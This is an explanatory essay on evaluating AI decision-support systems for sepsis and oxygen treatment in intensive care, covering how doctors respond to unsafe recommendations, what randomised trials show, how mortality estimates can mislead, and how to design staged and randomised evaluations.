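Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated unit with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation and could then change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme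 overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors also said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes doctors who would not stop the dose but would ask for a senior opinion. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened, or about six if every request for help had led to a refusal.

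Doctors could still be influenced by recommendations they rejected. After unsafe advice, their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For comparison, among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, a doctor's initial dose typically differed from the group's average by 0.04.

The experiment may overstate how well doctors would catch errors on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and doctors might check less carefully after seeing hundreds of sensible ones. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on skin conditions in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

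Doctors' caution also leads them to reject safe recommendations. If a system made 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the rates seen in the simulation, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Some of those 287 refusals may be good decisions, because "safe" here means only that the dose was not extreme. But a policy can improve on current practice only where it disagrees with doctors, and doctors are most likely to refuse its recommendations in those cases.

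*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 19 doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but mostly at the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including a predicted change in short-term mortality. The doctors did not clearly look at these more often when the advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The explanations could hardly have helped the doctors spot unsafe advice, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe.

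Results from a newer experiment on how doctors use poor advice are more encouraging. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. They estimated that it improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases each. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

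Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak recommendations helped by prompting physicians to reconsider. If so, some of the benefit of a treatment policy could come from the interruption rather than the recommended dose. Comparing the physicians' decisions with always following the advice does not settle this, because it does not show how the same physicians would have done without advice. Nobody treated these patients, so "optimal" also depends on a judgement about which treatment was best.

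### Trials of oxygen and fluids

Large randomised trials of the treatments themselves give some idea of how much a better policy could achieve. In UK-ROX, staff in 97 British units gave half of 16,500 ventilated patients the least oxygen that would keep their saturation at about 90%, and treated the others as usual. The Neurocritical Care Society's *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (2025) reports that the first group's exposure to extra oxygen was 29% lower. Critical Care Reviews lists 2,908 deaths within 90 days among 8,211 patients with the lower target, and 2,858 among 8,183 with usual care.

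Mega-ROX compares lower and higher oxygen targets in patients who need unplanned ventilation. MRINZ, the New Zealand research institute that leads it, has announced that the trial reached 40,000 participants. According to the ANZCTR trial registry, the size was chosen to detect differences in hospital mortality of well under one percentage point. The main result does not appear to be out yet.

CLOVERS compared restrictive and liberal fluid strategies in early sepsis. According to Critical Care Reviews, staff using the restrictive strategy gave extra fluid only as a rescue treatment, while those using the liberal strategy gave more fluid first and generally reserved vasopressors for blood pressure that stayed low.

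| Trial | Comparison | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-ROX | Lower oxygen target or usual care | 16,500 | 35.4% or 34.9% by day 90 |
| Mega-ROX | Lower or higher oxygen target | 40,000 | Main result awaited |
| CLOVERS | Restrictive or liberal fluids | 1,563 | 14.0% or 14.9% before discharge home by day 90 |

A simple calculation from the UK-ROX figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about one fewer death per 100 patients with the lower oxygen target to two more. CLOVERS was smaller, and its interval runs from 4.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients with restrictive fluids to 2.6 more. The CLOVERS result is relevant to the AI Clinician, which, like the restrictive strategy, recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors, but had a far larger estimated benefit.

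The trial closest to the oxygen-flow policy is *High-Flow or Standard Oxygen in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (2026). Of its 1,110 patients, all with low blood oxygen and rapid breathing, 556 received high-flow oxygen through the nose and 554 received standard oxygen. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups, according to MIMS's *High-flow oxygen therapy provides no survival advantage in hypoxemic respiratory failure* (2026). The trial compared two ways of delivering oxygen, so it does not show which flow is best for a patient already on a high-flow device.

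### What an average can hide

None of these trials refutes a policy that treats patients differently, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient:

| Patients | Deaths with lower target | Deaths with higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 33% | 37% |
| Type 2 | 37% | 33% |
| All | 35% | 35% |

A trial of the two targets would find no difference, but a policy that gave each type the better target would reduce mortality to 33%. *Evaluating the clinical and cost-effectiveness of a conservative approach to oxygen therapy*, the UK-ROX protocol, puts adult intensive-care admissions in the United Kingdom at about 184,000 a year, with over 30% of patients on ventilators. Two fewer deaths per 100 ventilated patients would save about 1,100 lives a year.

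The same arithmetic limits how large a gain is plausible. When two treatments have the same average result, choosing the better one for each patient improves that result by half the average size of the individual effects. In the table, the effects are four points and the gain is two. Zheng and colleagues reported that their oxygen policy cut mortality by a third. At UK-ROX's death rate, that would be a cut of nearly 12 points, so the choice of target would have to change patients' risk by about 23 points on average. With two types of patient, one would have a 23% risk with the lower target and 47% with the higher one, and the other would have the reverse.

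Effects that large are hard to believe. Researchers would probably have noticed them when comparing patients by diagnosis or severity, unless the effects depended on something nobody had examined. This is only a guide to scale, since Zheng and colleagues studied different patients over seven days. UK-ROX also does not set a strict upper limit on the gain, because a policy can choose among many doses and change them every hour, and usual care in the trial already allowed clinicians to adapt the oxygen to the patient.

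There is some evidence that the amount of oxygen matters, at least at the extremes. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, which argues for individual oxygen targets, counts three trials in critically ill adults with a difference in their main outcome:

- In a trial of 480 patients at one centre, 11.6% died with conservative oxygen and 20.2% with conventional oxygen. Researchers have criticised its design, and other trials have not found a similar benefit.
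- A trial of 442 patients with septic shock compared pure oxygen for 24 hours with usual treatment. It stopped early for safety, with more deaths and serious adverse events in the pure-oxygen group, though the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.
- Among 726 patients with COVID-19, those with a lower target for blood oxygen had more days alive without life support.

Researchers can also use finished trials to test an individualised rule. If a trial randomly assigned patients to one of two targets with equal probability, about half received the target the rule would have chosen, and their death rate estimates the death rate if everyone followed the rule. This comparison avoids the problem with the agreement charts criticised earlier, because chance, rather than how easy a patient was to treat, decided whose treatment matched the rule. Researchers would have to fix the rule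 before looking at the outcomes, and the method works best for a single decision at the start.

Mega-ROX includes separate trials for patients with sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest because its researchers expect that the best oxygen target may depend on the diagnosis. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) also starts from the lack of an average difference in fluid trials, but it predicts the best strategy for each patient from observational data, which reintroduces confounding by indication.

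### A number on a bedside screen

Suppose a man with pneumonia is on 45 litres of oxygen a minute, and a screen by his bed shows: "Recommended flow 25 L/min. Estimated mortality 5% instead of 8%." A doctor could easily take this to mean that turning down the oxygen will lower this man's risk of death from 8% to 5%.

The invented records behind the screen do not support that reading. Of 200 patients with similar measurements, 194 received more than 30 L/min, and 16 of those died within seven days, which is the 8%. The other six received between 20 and 30 L/min, and all survived. The 5% is a model's prediction. Six survivors are little reassurance, because even if a quarter of such patients died at the lower flow, all six would survive 18% of the time. Doctors may also have chosen the lower flow for these six because they were already recovering.

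Before acting on the number, the doctor would need to know:

| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Which outcome is it? | Death within seven days, so a death on day 8 counts as survival |
| Is it predicted or observed? | The 8% is observed and the 5% is predicted |
| Who chooses the later treatment? | The software chooses every later flow as well |
| How many similar patients received this dose? | Six of 200 |

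If the doctor accepts 25 L/min now but then manages the oxygen as usual, the 5% no longer applies, even if the model is perfect. Other systems' estimates may instead assume that clinicians take over after one recommended dose. A doctor should also check whether the estimate applies to this particular patient. Zheng and colleagues' 5.37% and 7.94% are averages for a whole group, and a very sick patient's risk could be several times higher.

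A more honest message would be less persuasive, but a doctor could use it. The screen would read: "Of 194 similar patients on more than 30 L/min, 16 died within seven days. None of the six similar patients on 20 to 30 L/min died, but six patients are too few to tell whether a lower flow is safer."

The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presents an association as an effect. The article is about OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study of when to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor. OVISS used past records, so it could not show that its rule reduced deaths. According to the article, no randomised trial has identified the best time to start vasopressin.

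### From silent running to a randomised trial

Developers can check for dangerous recommendations before the software enters a hospital. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in advance. Later studies can use such a list to count specific hazards.

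The next step is silent running, in which the software receives live data but staff on duty do not see its output. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to do this in two British hospital trusts and to show clinicians the recommendations only in a second stage. Silent running can reveal missing measurements, slow data feeds, hazardous doses, and whether predicted death rates under current care match the recorded ones. Because nobody acts on the recommendations, this stage cannot test whether the policy helps patients.

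Doctors then see the advice in a small study and remain free to ignore it. The AI Clinician's planned bedside study would have recorded failures and delays, whether doctors changed their prescriptions, and whether they would have intervened if a machine were giving the dose. It was designed to test whether the system worked in practice, and its target of 64 participants was too small to measure a difference in deaths. Success at this stage does not guarantee that patients will benefit. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

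The next step has to be a randomised trial, and its designers must decide whether to randomise patients or whole units. If doctors see the software's advice for only some patients, they may apply what they learn to the others, which would hide part of the effect. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls randomising wards or hospitals the gold standard for decision-support systems. But patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. If a trial had 80 units of 200 patients each, and 1% of the variation in deaths lay between units, its 16,000 patients would provide only about as much information as 5,400 randomised individually. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital installs the software is cheaper, but any other change over the same period could affect the result.

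The trial would have to be large in any case. UK-ROX had the power to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points, according to *The conservative oxygen hypothesis*, a blog post on oxygen trials. Detecting a difference of one point would take about six times as many patients, or roughly 100,000. If doctors refused 29% of the advice, as they did with safe recommendations in the simulation, and this reduced the benefit by 29%, the trial would need twice that many patients.

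If weak advice helps by making doctors think again, a trial against usual care could show a benefit that comes from the interruption rather than from the policy's recommendations. A third group, whose doctors are reminded to review the dose but receive no recommendation, would separate the two effects.

Researchers need to write the stopping rules before the first patient enters the trial. Checking results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm or a false success, so UK-ROX allowed only two interim analyses, after 4,500 and 10,000 patients, and required a p-value below 0.001 to stop. With 35% mortality, stopping would require a difference of about 4.7 percentage points at the first analysis and 3.1 at the second. That threshold is sensible for declaring a benefit, but for a new policy it would be reasonable to stop for harm on weaker evidence, as the researchers did in the trial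 of pure oxygen. A separate rule could pause the software after a set number of the hazards defined at the start, without waiting for deaths to accumulate. The developers should also keep the policy fixed during the trial, or it will be unclear which version the result applies to.

The main endpoint should be observed death from any cause at a fixed time after randomisation, such as the 90 days in UK-ROX. The software's predicted risk and doctors' agreement with its advice are not substitutes. Researchers should also follow survivors' recovery. ReachMD's *New Findings on Conservative Oxygen After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes an oxygen trial that counted survival with a good functional outcome at 180 days, and *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (2026) examines long-term function after sepsis. The main analysis should include every patient in the group they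 were randomly assigned to, even if the doctor ignored the software. Leaving out patients whose doctors refused the advice would make the groups unequal, since doctors may refuse it most often for the patients who worry them.
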